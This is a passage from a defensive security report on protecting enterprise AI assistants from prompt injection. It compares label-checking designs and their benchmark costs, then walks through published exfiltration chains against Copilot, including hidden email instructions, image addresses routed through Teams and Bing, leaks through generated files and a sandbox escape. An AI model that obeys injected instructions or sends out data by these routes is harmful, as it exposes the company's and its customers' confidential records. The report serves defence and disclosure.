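| The model tries to email the records to the outside address | Untrusted | The account manager | **Refused.** Untrusted text influenced the decision, and the recipient may not read the records |

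The attack fooled the model but still failed, because the software did not rely on the model to determine whether the email was genuine. But the check would also block the message to the warehouse manager, since the model would be writing it after reading the outsider's email.

In a better plan, the planning model doesn't open the placeholder. It calls the reading model to extract the delivery dates, receives a second placeholder and sends that placeholder's contents to the warehouse manager. The decision to send and the recipient both come from the account manager's request, so the software allows the call. The hidden instructions reach only the reading model, which can't act on them but could still return a false date.

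Under the second half of the sending rule, the outsider's email could still make the assistant reply that the company accepts a lower price. The software would allow the reply because it contains nothing the outsider may not read, and the company might have to honour that price. For mail that leaves the company, the vendor should require the decision to send to be based on trusted text.

### What the checks cost

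Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. They used GPT-4o, now an old model. In their tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant, compared with 21 against FIDES with its checks off and none with them on. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary assistant, no checks | Ordinary assistant with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
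|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Full protection cut the average task completion rate across the four settings from 84% to 50%, a loss few companies would accept. However, much of the loss came from the model rather than the design. In the office setting, 95% of the tasks could be planned without looking at untrusted text, but GPT-4o often confused the placeholders or made unnecessary calls. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

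Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to label checking. The comparisons pit a protected assistant that can never ask for help against an unprotected one that can do anything, whereas real products usually ask for approval before important actions. They think it is fairer to measure how many tasks an assistant completes without interrupting anyone. On AgentDojo with the o3-mini model, an assistant that asked before every important action completed 24.3% of tasks without interruption. Adding label checks, so that it asked only when a call broke a rule, raised this to 35.5%. FIDES reached 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, a version that tells the planning model about the labels and rules in advance, reached 59.1%.

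This argument is a good one when an assistant can send mail or change records, since users would otherwise face constant requests for approval. It matters less for an assistant that only searches.

CaMeL's drawbacks are less clear. Kolluri and colleagues say that designs of this type have lost up to 30% of completed tasks on AgentDojo, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss comparatively modest. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences. Running a second model to read the untrusted text also costs money.

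Filters can reduce an assistant's usefulness just as much. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks tailored to each defence, the PIGuard filter cut the share of tasks DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A vendor that gives up that much usefulness should get a security guarantee in return.

### What gets past the checks

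The guarantee depends on correct labels. FIDES treats the user's message as trusted, so a supplier's contract that the account manager pastes into the prompt box would also count as trusted, as would a prompt filled in by an outsider's link. The vendor needs a separate way to mark such text as untrusted.

Labelling text by location is also risky. Microsoft and GitHub, its service for storing code, have worked together to label files from private projects as trusted and files from public ones as untrusted. If the example company similarly trusted everything on its own mail system, the outsider's email would become trusted as soon as a colleague forwarded it.

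Default labels matter because developers forget to label tool output. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warned that FIDES would treat unlabelled output as trusted. The default in Microsoft's product documentation is safer because it treats unlabelled output as untrusted, but it also treats that output as public. If nobody labelled the connector to the customer database, the secrecy check would let customer records out through a public channel.

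Even with perfect labels, FIDES controls only the direct movement of data. Suppose hidden instructions tell the assistant to look up one web page if a customer is behind on payments and a different page if not. Neither request contains customer data, but an outsider who can see which page the assistant visits learns whether the customer is behind. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such signals because that would essentially forbid any call an outsider could observe once the assistant had read something secret. Information usually leaks this way slowly, one small fact at a time, so the risk is reasonable for delivery dates but perhaps not for details of a takeover bid.

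Injections can also spread when one assistant hands work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an injection that starts in a database and passes from one agent to another. If the first agent doesn't send the labels with the message, the second has no basis for treating the message as untrusted.

### Why open-ended search is hard

Planning before reading works well when the employee says exactly what she wants done. If she asks the assistant to deal with whatever her customers need today, it can't plan until it has read their emails, which are the text it isn't supposed to obey.

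Untrusted text, such as an email, can steer an assistant more easily when the user leaves more decisions to the assistant. In the banking tasks of *AutoDojo*, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user had specified everything.

FIDES partly solves this problem by letting the planning model query the reading model for an answer from a fixed set, such as yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting. A yes or no has no room for hidden instructions, so the vendor can pass it to the planning model. But the outsider can still control the answer. If the assistant offers five possible actions, a malicious email can cause any one of them to be chosen, so each has to be safe even when chosen wrongly.

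Plain questions are difficult for a different reason. When the account manager asks which delivery dates the company promised, the assistant doesn't need to send or change anything. Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as harmless and don't check it. But the outsider's email could make the reading model report the wrong date or leave out another customer's complaint. The warehouse might then ship the goods a week late, even though no data leaked and no label check failed.

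The vendor can have the assistant show where each claim came from. This is more practical than requiring answers to use only trusted text, which would prevent the assistant from reporting what a customer wrote. An answer might give two dates, 14 March from the order system and 21 March from an email sent by an outside address, and the account manager can then investigate. The reading model can also process each email separately, so that a malicious one can't change what the assistant reports from the others, but this makes questions that depend on several emails harder to answer.

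Biased answers are even harder to prevent. If a user asks which of three suppliers is the most reliable, and one supplier's brochure includes self-praise aimed at the assistant, no rule about labels can determine how much weight the assistant should give it.

### Simpler rules

A vendor can apply the same principle without tracking labels on every value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including the dual LLM and CaMeL's approach of writing a program.

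The action selector is the strictest design. The model matches the request to one of a few predefined actions and never receives the results. At the example company, the assistant could open the right order page but couldn't summarise it. Plan-then-execute is less strict. The model lists its tool calls before reading any untrusted text, and the software blocks any call not on the list. Instructions injected through an email can't add a call, but they can change the text of a message the plan already includes.

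In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model processes each document and returns a simple result, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious document can then corrupt only its own result. The last pattern, context minimisation, deletes the user's prompt once the software has turned it into a database query, so the prompt can't distort the answer. This helps when the user is the attacker or has pasted in an attacker's text.

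Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect plan-then-execute to make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, since strangers' emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. Results on AgentDojo's office tasks support this view of the design, though GPT-4o's failures show that the loss can still be large with a weak model.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. It lists three properties: the assistant processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate outside. Until someone can reliably detect injections, an assistant should have at most two of these in one session unless a person supervises it. The example company's assistant has the first two as soon as someone connects the mailbox, so it may search and answer freely but needs approval to send mail or update a record.

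The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for a leak but also covers harmful changes, such as deleting a record. It is cruder than FIDES because it restricts every message in the session, even those that untrusted text hasn't influenced. But a customer can apply it using only a list of connectors and what each can do. Meta acknowledges that an assistant can satisfy the rule and still give misinformation.

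An assistant can also start with all its tools and lose the dangerous ones when it first reads untrusted text, much as David C recommends. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this is sufficient if the assistant never gets those tools back and each injection can trigger only one call, at a point fixed in advance. The proof does not cover a model that inspects a secret before deciding whether to follow the injection, a case that is roughly the slow leak FIDES leaves open.

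### Asking the employee to approve

When an action breaks a rule, the software can refuse it or ask the employee to approve it. Many assistants ask before any important action, whether or not they track labels. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

Approval works best when the employee expected the action and can see all of it. If the account manager asked for an email to the warehouse manager and the screen shows a message to a stranger, she will probably notice. If the recipient is correct and the message is plausible, she is less likely to notice customer data hidden in characters that don't display. Reviewing is harder still on a voice device. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn against exempting emails to coworkers from approval, since an attacker may want the assistant to ask a coworker to approve something or ignore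 an alert.

The main problem with approval prompts is that people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so this alone doesn't show that users are careless. But in a test with deliberately dangerous commands, people caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier caught 89%, according to the developer website Hyrax. People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval, and the test concerned programmers' commands rather than office email. Even so, the catch rate is too low for vendors to treat manual approval as a reliable defence.

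Hyrax also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans the assistant proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully. They may also reject plans because they want something different. Either way, it is easier to give serious thought to one request to approve a whole plan than to twenty requests to approve its steps.

Label checks reduce the number of questions the user has to answer. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, where approving the email once replaces ten separate approvals. That single approval is riskier, because the software then treats the whole email as trusted. If the email contains white text on a white background, the account manager would be approving instructions she can't see. The screen must therefore show the text exactly as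 the model will receive it.

The approval screen for an action should show the full message and attachments, every recipient, who would gain access to information they couldn't see before, and what content prompted the action. For example, it could warn an account manager that the assistant is trying to send 200 customer records outside the company after reading an email from an unknown sender. The software should take these facts from the labels and the tool call, because an attacker who controls the model can also control any explanation it writes. Microsoft says the approvals in its FIDES release are still coarse, because they show little beyond the tool's name and the label that caused the refusal.

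### Which products use these designs

Microsoft has gone furthest in releasing label checks, but mainly for software developers. In May 2026 it added FIDES to Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft describes the feature as experimental, and developers must turn it on and write their agents in Python. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a text window, also has experimental support, but only for some tools.

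None of this shows that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product office workers use, checks labels in the same way. In July 2025, Microsoft listed FIDES and the design patterns as research, separately from the defences it already used. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* now recommends information-flow control to companies that build their own assistants, with human approval as the last line of defence.

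Google's position is similar. CaMeL came from its research laboratory, but Google's list of defences for Gemini, from the time of Gemini 2.5, includes a user confirmation step and does not mention CaMeL. By April 2026, the Workspace version also had fixed rules about which tools may follow one another, according to a summary on daily.dev. Such rules are deterministic but can work without tracking where each piece of data came from.

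Glean's paid add-on includes a beta check on agents' actions. Buyers considering the add-on should ask whether the check relies on where the data came from or on another model's assessment of the action, because only a check based on the data's origin can rule out an outcome.

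## Controlling what leaves the assistant

An attacker who fools the model with an email still has to get the data out of the company. The vendor's last chance to stop the theft is output control, which is everything its software does with the model's output before it reaches a screen, a file or another system. The software can check an answer and block harmful text, secrets or sensitive data. It can also block the routes an answer could use to send data out of the company, whatever the answer contains.

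### Judging the content of an answer

An output content filter reads the model's reply and blocks it, removes part of it or adds a warning. Microsoft runs classifiers that look for harmful content in both users' prompts and Copilot's responses. Checking responses helps against jailbreaks because an employee can disguise a request for malware in many ways, but a useful answer usually has to contain the malware, which the filter can look for.

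Passwords and access keys often follow a fixed format, so a filter can find many of them by matching patterns. Sensitive business data rarely has a fixed format, so the vendor can use the customer's labels to identify it. Microsoft says Copilot applies a company's data loss prevention (DLP) rules to its responses, and that answers and new files inherit the sensitivity labels of the documents they draw on. If an account manager asks for a summary of a confidential price list, the summary is also marked confidential, which makes her less likely to forward it by mistake.

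Content filters are much less effective against malicious instructions in an outsider's email. The answer appears on the account manager's screen, and she is allowed to read every record in it, so nothing in it should trigger the filter. If the answer also contains an image address that sends some of the data out, that data may be abbreviated or encoded and no longer look like a customer record. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the Copilot flaw, suggests flagging long runs of random-looking characters and unusually long replies to short questions, but a single price or delivery date is too short for these checks to catch.

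Reddy and Gujral also rated eight defences against each step of that attack. They expected that monitoring for sensitive data and suspicious addresses would not stop a leak that needs no click, but that strict limits on where the app may load images from would. These ratings are informed guesses, because they ran no experiments. Later attacks on Copilot showed how hard it is to make such limits strict enough.

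### How data gets out

Most routes for leaking data from an assistant work because a web address can carry data as well as name a destination. When a program requests an address, the server receives the whole address and usually records it, regardless of what it sends back. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker who gets an assistant to request an address containing private information can read it in those records.

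| Exit | How data leaves | Matching control |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The employee's browser requests a picture from an address that contains the data | Load pictures only from servers that never fetch outside addresses |
| Links | The employee clicks an address that contains the data, or a chat app opens it to show a preview | Remove outside addresses that the model composed, and turn previews off |
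| Generated files | A new document contains such an address, and a program that processes the document requests it | Strip outside references before saving, and stop the processing servers from contacting outside addresses |
| Code run in a sandbox | The code contacts an outside server itself | Give the sandbox no network connection, and enforce this from outside the sandbox |
| Web searches and page visits | The search terms or the page's address contain the data | Search a stored copy of the web, or open only addresses that were already public |
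| Messages and records written by tools | The tool sends the data to an outsider or writes it where an outsider can read it | Have the employee approve the recipient and the content, and check who can read the destination |

Images are the most dangerous of these in a chat window because the browser loads them automatically. The usual control is a content security policy, in which the app lists the servers the browser may contact. The browser then blocks images from any other server.

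A link normally sends a request only when the employee clicks it, which gives them a chance to notice something odd. However, PromptArmor points out that chat apps such as Slack and Telegram open links to show a preview, which sends the same request without a click. A vendor that lets employees use its assistant through such an app has to prevent these requests too. This is easy in Slack, where the program posting a message can tell Slack not to preview its links (Willison, 2024).

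Generated files and sandboxes are newer ways for data to leave the assistant. Assistants now save answers as Word or PowerPoint documents, which can refer to a picture or page stored elsewhere. Any program that opens, scans or previews the document may request that address. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the vendor runs code the model has written, for example to add up figures in a spreadsheet. The code can do anything the sandbox permits, so the isolation must work even when the code is hostile.

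A web search sends its terms to the search company rather than the attacker, so a search alone will rarely deliver stolen data. The risk is greater when the assistant opens a page the attacker controls. Researchers found this kind of leak, ShadowLeak, in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources to write a report. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero click ShadowLeak vulnerability*, the attack left no evidence on the customer's network. A company therefore can't rely on its own firewall to stop data from leaving through the vendor's servers.

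Messages are the most obvious way for data to leave, and most vendors ask for approval before the assistant sends one. An exception that looks harmless can defeat this safeguard. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose agents could email the user's own inbox without approval. These emails stayed inside the company, but they could contain external images, which loaded when the user opened the message and could leak data. OneDrive can also create download links that work without a further sign-in, so leaking one short link could expose a whole file.

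### Five leaks from Copilot

Microsoft says in its security documentation that it removes unnecessary ways for data to leave Copilot. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, in May 2023 Microsoft used a content security policy to stop Bing Chat, an earlier assistant, from loading outside images. Researchers have since published five chains of flaws that still got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

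The first was EchoLeak, in June 2025, which began with an email to an employee. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how each control failed. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because it read like instructions to its human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, its answer included an image address containing company data. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links and images from its answers, but the software recognised only the most common of several ways to write them in Markdown, the simple formatting language that models use.

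The last control, the browser's list of permitted image servers, blocked direct requests to the attacker's server. But one of the list's nearly 30 entries covered Teams, which had a service that fetched outside addresses on request. The browser requested the image through Teams, which forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the data still in the address. Copilot also left the email out of its cited sources, so the employee had no sign of where the problem came from.

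Microsoft could have avoided the Markdown failure by listing what an answer may contain instead of what it may not. Reddy and Gujral recommend limiting answers to a small set of safe elements and dropping everything else. That rule removes any notation the programmers forgot, including the one that got past Microsoft's rule.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) describes the next attack chain. The attack required one click on a link to Microsoft's own website, which ran a prefilled prompt in Copilot's enterprise search. Microsoft had a control that turned any web code in an answer into plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so it requested the image before the control acted. The list of permitted servers failed much as it had in EchoLeak, because it included Bing, whose image search fetched pictures from outside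 addresses.

The control that acted too late is simple to correct. Varonis recommends cleaning the answer as the browser displays it rather than afterwards. The Bing problem is harder to excuse, because Bing was on the list Ravia published a year earlier.

In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced the three ReLeak chains, each of which began with an email and needed no click. They came from Cato AI Labs, the team that, as Aim Labs, had discovered EchoLeak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the chains.

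The first ReLeak chain, like SearchLeak, used an image that Bing fetched. The image controls again allowed the browser to contact a server that would forward the request. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes the resemblance and adds that SearchLeak needed at least one click.

In the second chain, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address with confidential data in it. Microsoft's servers requested that address when they processed the file in the background. In the researchers' tests, this happened between one and eight minutes after the chat ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Controls in the chat window could not have helped, because the request came from another machine. Microsoft needed to remove the address before saving the file, or stop the background servers from requesting it.

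The third chain got past the network isolation of Copilot's code sandbox and sent data straight to an outside server. Antipov points out that Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves such sandboxes. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) had already reported in August that the sandbox could fail to contain the code it ran.

### Trusted services and new features

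In four of the five chains, a Microsoft service made the request that reached the attacker. The browser was allowed to contact Teams and Bing, and Microsoft's file servers were allowed to contact the internet. This is another confused deputy problem, with a web service in place of the model. A content security policy controls which servers the browser contacts, but not what those servers do next, so an attacker can bypass it through a single permitted server that fetches any address on request.

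The other cause was that Copilot gained new abilities, including creating files and running code. Faisal observes that each new ability became a new way for data to leave. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* gives another example, in which data left through Copilot's feature for previewing web code.

This record can be read as evidence that blocking the routes by which data leaves doesn't work. Microsoft said in 2025 that it responds to a reported flaw by looking for variants and addressing the whole class. By then it had blocked leaks through Markdown images and certain untrusted links. Yet a similar route still worked when researchers reported the ReLeak flaws between late July and August 2026, only weeks after Varonis had described the leak through Bing. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security, but the repeated use of Bing supports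 its complaint.

The number of possible exits for data also favours the attacker, because a vendor has to find them all while an attacker needs only one. Embrace The Red counts more than 80 Microsoft products called Copilot. AI is making the search for exits easier. Cato's team used AI agents to generate test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

The other reading is that closing exits works if the vendor reviews every new feature as a possible exit. None of the five chains showed that an exit could not be closed. Each depended on a particular mistake, such as an incomplete list of notations or a cleaning step that ran too late, and Microsoft could correct it on its own servers for every customer. No vendor can correct the confusion between instructions and data in this way. The published flaws also don't show how many attacks the controls stopped, because researchers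 seldom write up exits they found closed.

The second reading is more convincing, but it makes Microsoft's claim much weaker. "Unnecessary" exits are the easy ones to remove. Bing's image search and background processing of files both served a purpose, which is presumably why they still had internet access. Microsoft's statement is best read as a description of its policy, not as assurance that the current product has no open exits.

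Reviewing every feature is also hard to keep up across dozens of teams. A vendor can reduce this work by routing all outgoing requests through one gateway that blocks anything unapproved. If a team added file generation, its servers couldn't reach the internet until someone had considered the risk. For images, Reddy and Gujral suggest a proxy that loads only addresses carrying the vendor's digital signature. An address that the model composed would have no signature, as long as the vendor's software never signs addresses taken from the model's output.

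### What Google and OpenAI document

In a passage quoted by Checkmarx, a software security company, Google says that its software "identifies external image URLs and will not render them", and concludes that an EchoLeak-style image leak doesn't apply to Gemini. This rule is stricter than a list of permitted servers because it leaves no trusted server to misuse. But GeminiJack took data out of Gemini Enterprise through an external image, so in that product the rule either did not run or missed the image. The rule also doesn't cover links that an employee might click, which need their own control.

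OpenAI lets ChatGPT open a web address automatically only if that exact address is in a collection of public addresses. A separate program gathers them from the web, much as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations. If an address isn't in the collection, ChatGPT has to find another source or warn the user first. OpenAI also considered a list of trusted sites but decided that it wasn't enough. Many reputable sites redirect visitors, so a request can begin at a trusted address and end at the attacker's.

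Checking whether an address was already on the public web is a better test than checking the site's reputation, because an address the model has just made up to hold the account manager's customer list is very unlikely to have appeared there. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that when the software asks for approval, it shows the user the information that would go to the third party. The account manager can then judge the data itself instead of interpreting a long web address.

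Embrace The Red, which had reported ChatGPT's image leak to OpenAI in 2023, calls the check a significant improvement but doubts that every team at OpenAI will use it. The doubt has some basis, because OpenAI's earlier version of the control was missing from the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone. Microsoft's difficulties with Bing and Google's with Gemini Enterprise suggest that it is common for a company to have a sound control and still ship a product that doesn't apply it.

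OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off routes by which data can leave the assistant. OpenAI introduced it in February for a small group of high-risk users, such as executives and security teams, and said that most users did not need it (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal and small-business accounts.

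OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that limits ChatGPT's web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that ChatGPT makes no live request an attacker could observe. The setting turns off Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself. It also prevents ChatGPT from downloading files and from giving network access to code written in Canvas, its editing window. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, although users can still upload and generate them.

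Connected apps are the main gap that Lockdown Mode leaves for a company. In administrator-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically switch off every app, so the administrator must choose which apps and actions to allow. If the example company let an app send email, data could still leave in those messages. Lockdown Mode also has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI says the setting does not guarantee that data can't leave, and lists enabled apps and undiscovered techniques among the remaining risks.

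Microsoft tries to block the routes by which data can leave the assistant while keeping the features that create them. This protects all customers, including those who never change their settings, but it depends on Microsoft finding every route. Lockdown Mode removes whole features, which is much easier to get right but protects only the people who turn it on. An enterprise search vendor should combine the two approaches by blocking outside images, automatic previews and sandbox networking for all customers, and offering a stricter setting for employees whose data is especially valuable.

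### What a test of a block can prove

A fixed block is easier to test than a classifier because the tester can leave the model out. To test the rule on images, the vendor can give its display software an answer that contains an outside image and check whether the software sends any request. If it sends none, the block works for that answer no matter what email an attacker used to get the model to write it. Engineers can reproduce any failure, fix it and add the case to their routine tests.

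Testing a classifier gives only an estimate of how often attacks will get past it. If each attack has probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest success rate that is still plausible after a test with no successes. After 1,000 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and at that rate another 1,000 attempts would very probably include at least one success. This estimate also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but an adaptive attacker will deliberately use different ones.

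The advantage depends on where the block is. Copilot's removal of links was also a fixed rule in ordinary code, and it failed because links could be written in ways the programmers hadn't considered. A test with the usual notation would have passed. Putting the block at a point that every request must cross, such as the sandbox's network connection, is much safer because the tester has far fewer cases to try. The tester also has to check at the right time, since examining only Copilot's finished answers would have missed SearchLeak, and stopping when the chat closed would have missed the leak through generated files.

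Passing such a test doesn't show that untested exits are closed. A vendor can establish that outside images don't load in its web app and still have an open exit in its phone app. Vendors therefore have good reason to repeat the tests whenever a feature changes and to publish which exits and apps they covered.

### What blocks cost employees

Closing some exits disrupts users' work much more than closing others. Blocking outside images would hardly inconvenience the account manager, because the charts and photographs she needs are mostly in the company's own files and can still load. Turning off link previews would inconvenience her even less. A sandbox without a network connection can still add up a spreadsheet, since the software can supply the file beforehand.

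Restricting links and web access blocks more useful answers. If a customer asks where an order is, the most helpful answer may include a link to the carrier's tracking page, with the parcel number in the address. A strict rule would remove this link because its address is new, comes from outside the company and contains customer data. The vendor could instead let the company approve the carrier's site and have ordinary code build the link from the order record, so the model never writes the address.

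With Lockdown Mode, web results may be out of date or missing, which would be a serious loss for an employee who follows prices or news. Asking for approval every time also has a drawback. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through them, and the low catch rate in tests of Claude Code's permission prompts suggests this concern is realistic. Vendors should therefore save warnings for requests that are both unusual and risky, and silently refuse those that no employee would miss, such as an image from an unknown server.

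### Hard cases

An assistant can leak data through a link even if the address contains none, because its choice of page can reveal part of a secret. Neither OpenAI's check nor FIDES stops this slow leak. An attacker who owns a website with many public pages can exploit it using addresses already in OpenAI's collection. Embrace The Red says that OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its own paper.

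The amount of data is small but not always negligible. One choice among N pages can reveal at most log₂ N bits. Two pages allow only a yes or no, but 1,024 pages allow 10 bits, so two visits could convey a six-digit price. Embrace The Red suggests stopping the assistant from requesting the same address twice in a session, or reusing a stored copy for a few minutes, which would make longer secrets harder to send. A vendor could also limit visits to any one unfamiliar site to cap the total leak. Lockdown Mode avoids the problem in web browsing because the outsider never sees a request for a stored page.

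An assistant can leak data into a shared file without making any outside request, so a network block would not stop it. Suppose hidden instructions make the assistant copy customer records into a project document that 50 colleagues can open. Colleagues who had no permission to see those records can now read them. If a supplier is a guest on the project, the supplier may be able to read them too, with no image or link involved.

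Data can therefore escape without leaving the company's network, if it moves to a place with more readers than it had before. OpenAI takes this approach in its advice on apps for people who use Lockdown Mode. It recommends against letting an assistant write to even a trusted app unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the change, and it urges caution where only a limited group can see it. A vendor can automate the decision with the FIDES rule on readers, by comparing who may read the records with who may read the document. The check has to use current permissions, and it can't prevent a colleague from sharing the document more widely later.

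The last case is a false answer, such as a wrong delivery date from a malicious email. The answer contains no link, secret or forbidden text, so blocking every outbound channel wouldn't help, and a content filter can't detect the error unless it can check the order system. OpenAI also acknowledges that malicious instructions in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer in Lockdown Mode.

A false answer can also lead the employee to send data out herself. If the assistant tells her that a customer's auditors have a new email address and are waiting for the account records, she may send the records from her own mail program. The vendor's software never handles that message, so its output controls can't stop it. Showing the source of each claim would help here too, because she could see that the new address came from an unknown sender.

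## What the vendor should disclose

The example company can't see whether the vendor blocks outside images, which model wrote an answer or what went wrong last month, because this all happens on the vendor's servers. It has to rely on what the vendor tells it to decide what to connect and how far to trust the assistant.

A description of the design helps the company choose which data to connect and which settings to change. Test results help it decide whether to buy a filter, or whether to let the assistant send mail without approval. An account of past flaws helps it decide whether to search its logs for a leak and warn its own customers. If the vendor publishes only a list of defences, the company will not learn that one of them failed for five months.

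### How the product is built

A design disclosure should begin with the data path, meaning every place where the vendor copies, stores or processes the company's data, and who runs each one. In a white paper comparing Copilot with competitors, Microsoft warns that connectors can carry data out of a customer's Microsoft 365 environment. The warning is fair, though it benefits Microsoft. If the example company learns that a connector sends customer records through a second supplier, it can leave the connector off or negotiate terms with that supplier.

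The vendor should also name the models it uses and announce changes in advance, because models differ widely in their resistance to injection and a new one can invalidate earlier test results. Microsoft says it catches harmful regressions whenever it changes Copilot's prompt, model or coordinating software. That is good practice, but a company that tested Copilot in March can't know whether its results still apply in May unless Microsoft discloses any changes made since.

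The vendor should list every exit and state whether it is open, closed or under the customer's control in each app. Customers cannot act on Microsoft's assurance that it has removed "unnecessary" exits. A list that included file generation would at least have let a cautious company ask which servers process the files and whether those servers can reach the internet.

The vendor should also disclose which defences are on by default, which the customer has to switch on, and which cost extra. Gupta (2026), in *How does Glean keep sensitive data secure while still using AI?*, lists protection against prompt injection alongside permission enforcement, but doesn't mention that the injection protection requires a paid add-on. Glean is more careful about unfinished features. Its product page marks some as "beta" and others, including separate policies for selected agents, as "coming soon", so a buyer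 won't rely on a control that doesn't exist yet.

The vendor should state known limits in terms a customer can check. Gupta says that Glean reflects permission changes made in the original app but doesn't say how quickly, so a customer can't tell how long a newly restricted file stays searchable. OpenAI does this better in its description of Lockdown Mode, which names the risks that remain after a user turns the setting on.

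All of this assumes the documentation is accurate. Microsoft promised that Copilot's code sandbox had no network access, but one of the ReLeak attacks got data out of it. A vendor should therefore say when it last tested each exit it describes as closed, and in which apps.

### What makes a test score meaningful

A vendor can make almost any filter look good by choosing the test. A buyer needs the following details to interpret a score.

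| Detail | What it should include | Why the score means little without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack set | Who wrote the attacks, whether they arrived as prompts, emails or files, and what counted as success | A filter tested on typed jailbreaks may miss instructions in an email |
| Attempts | The number of tries allowed for each goal | An attack that fails once may succeed within a hundred tries |
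| Adaptation | Whether attackers could change the attack after seeing the result | A defence that stops fixed attacks may fail against adaptive ones |
| False positives | The share of harmless items blocked, and where those items came from | A filter can catch every attack by blocking everything |
| Version and settings | The product version, the model, and any paid or optional defences | A customer on the base tier may lack the defence that earned the score |
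| Date | When the test took place | Models and attacks both change within months |

The score should also describe the whole assistant, because a customer wants to know how often a malicious email can get data out of the finished product. Model providers' system cards mostly cover the model.

The disclosure can be short, as this invented example shows. In November 2026, testers emailed attacks to version 8.2 of an assistant running on its default settings. They had 200 goals, such as getting the assistant to send a customer record to an outside address, and could make up to 100 adaptive attempts at each. They achieved 24 of the goals. The filter blocked 160 of 20,000 ordinary business emails.

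The example company can work out from those sentences that the attackers succeeded at 12% of the goals, though with only 200 goals the true rate could plausibly lie between 8% and 17%. The filter blocked 0.8% of harmless mail, which would be about 400 of the 50,000 items the company receives each day. Most companies would conclude that the assistant shouldn't send customer records without approval.

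In October 2026, Glean's product page advertised detection of injection attacks "with 96.9% accuracy" but did not describe the test. Readers could not tell from the page whether the figure covered direct attacks, indirect attacks or both.

Honest disclosure puts vendors at a commercial disadvantage. A vendor that publishes a 12% failure rate under persistent attack will look worse than a competitor that advertises 96.9% accuracy, even if the first vendor's product is much safer. Buyers can reduce this disadvantage by asking every bidder for the details in the table and treating a missing answer as a bad one.

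### What vendors publish now

Microsoft, Google and Glean each disclose useful information, but in different areas. Vendors often rewrite their disclosure pages, so the last column gives the date of the version compared.

| Vendor | Design | Test results | Flaws | Version compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Describes Copilot's filters, approval steps and permission limits, but gives no full list of exits | Says the security firm Casaba tested nine versions of Copilot and offers a report for download, but gives no attack success rate | Publishes CVEs for critical cloud flaws | Security page, December 2025; CVE record, June 2026 |
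| Google | Lists Gemini's layers of defence, including a rule against showing outside images | Gives detailed results for adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5, but for the model only | Confirmed the GeminiJack repair, but according to Noma gave no technical details | Test paper, 2025; Workspace post, April 2026 |
| Glean | Describes permissions and indexing controls, and marks unfinished features | Gives an accuracy figure without a test description | Invites reports through a bug bounty | Product page, October 2026; community post, November 2026 |

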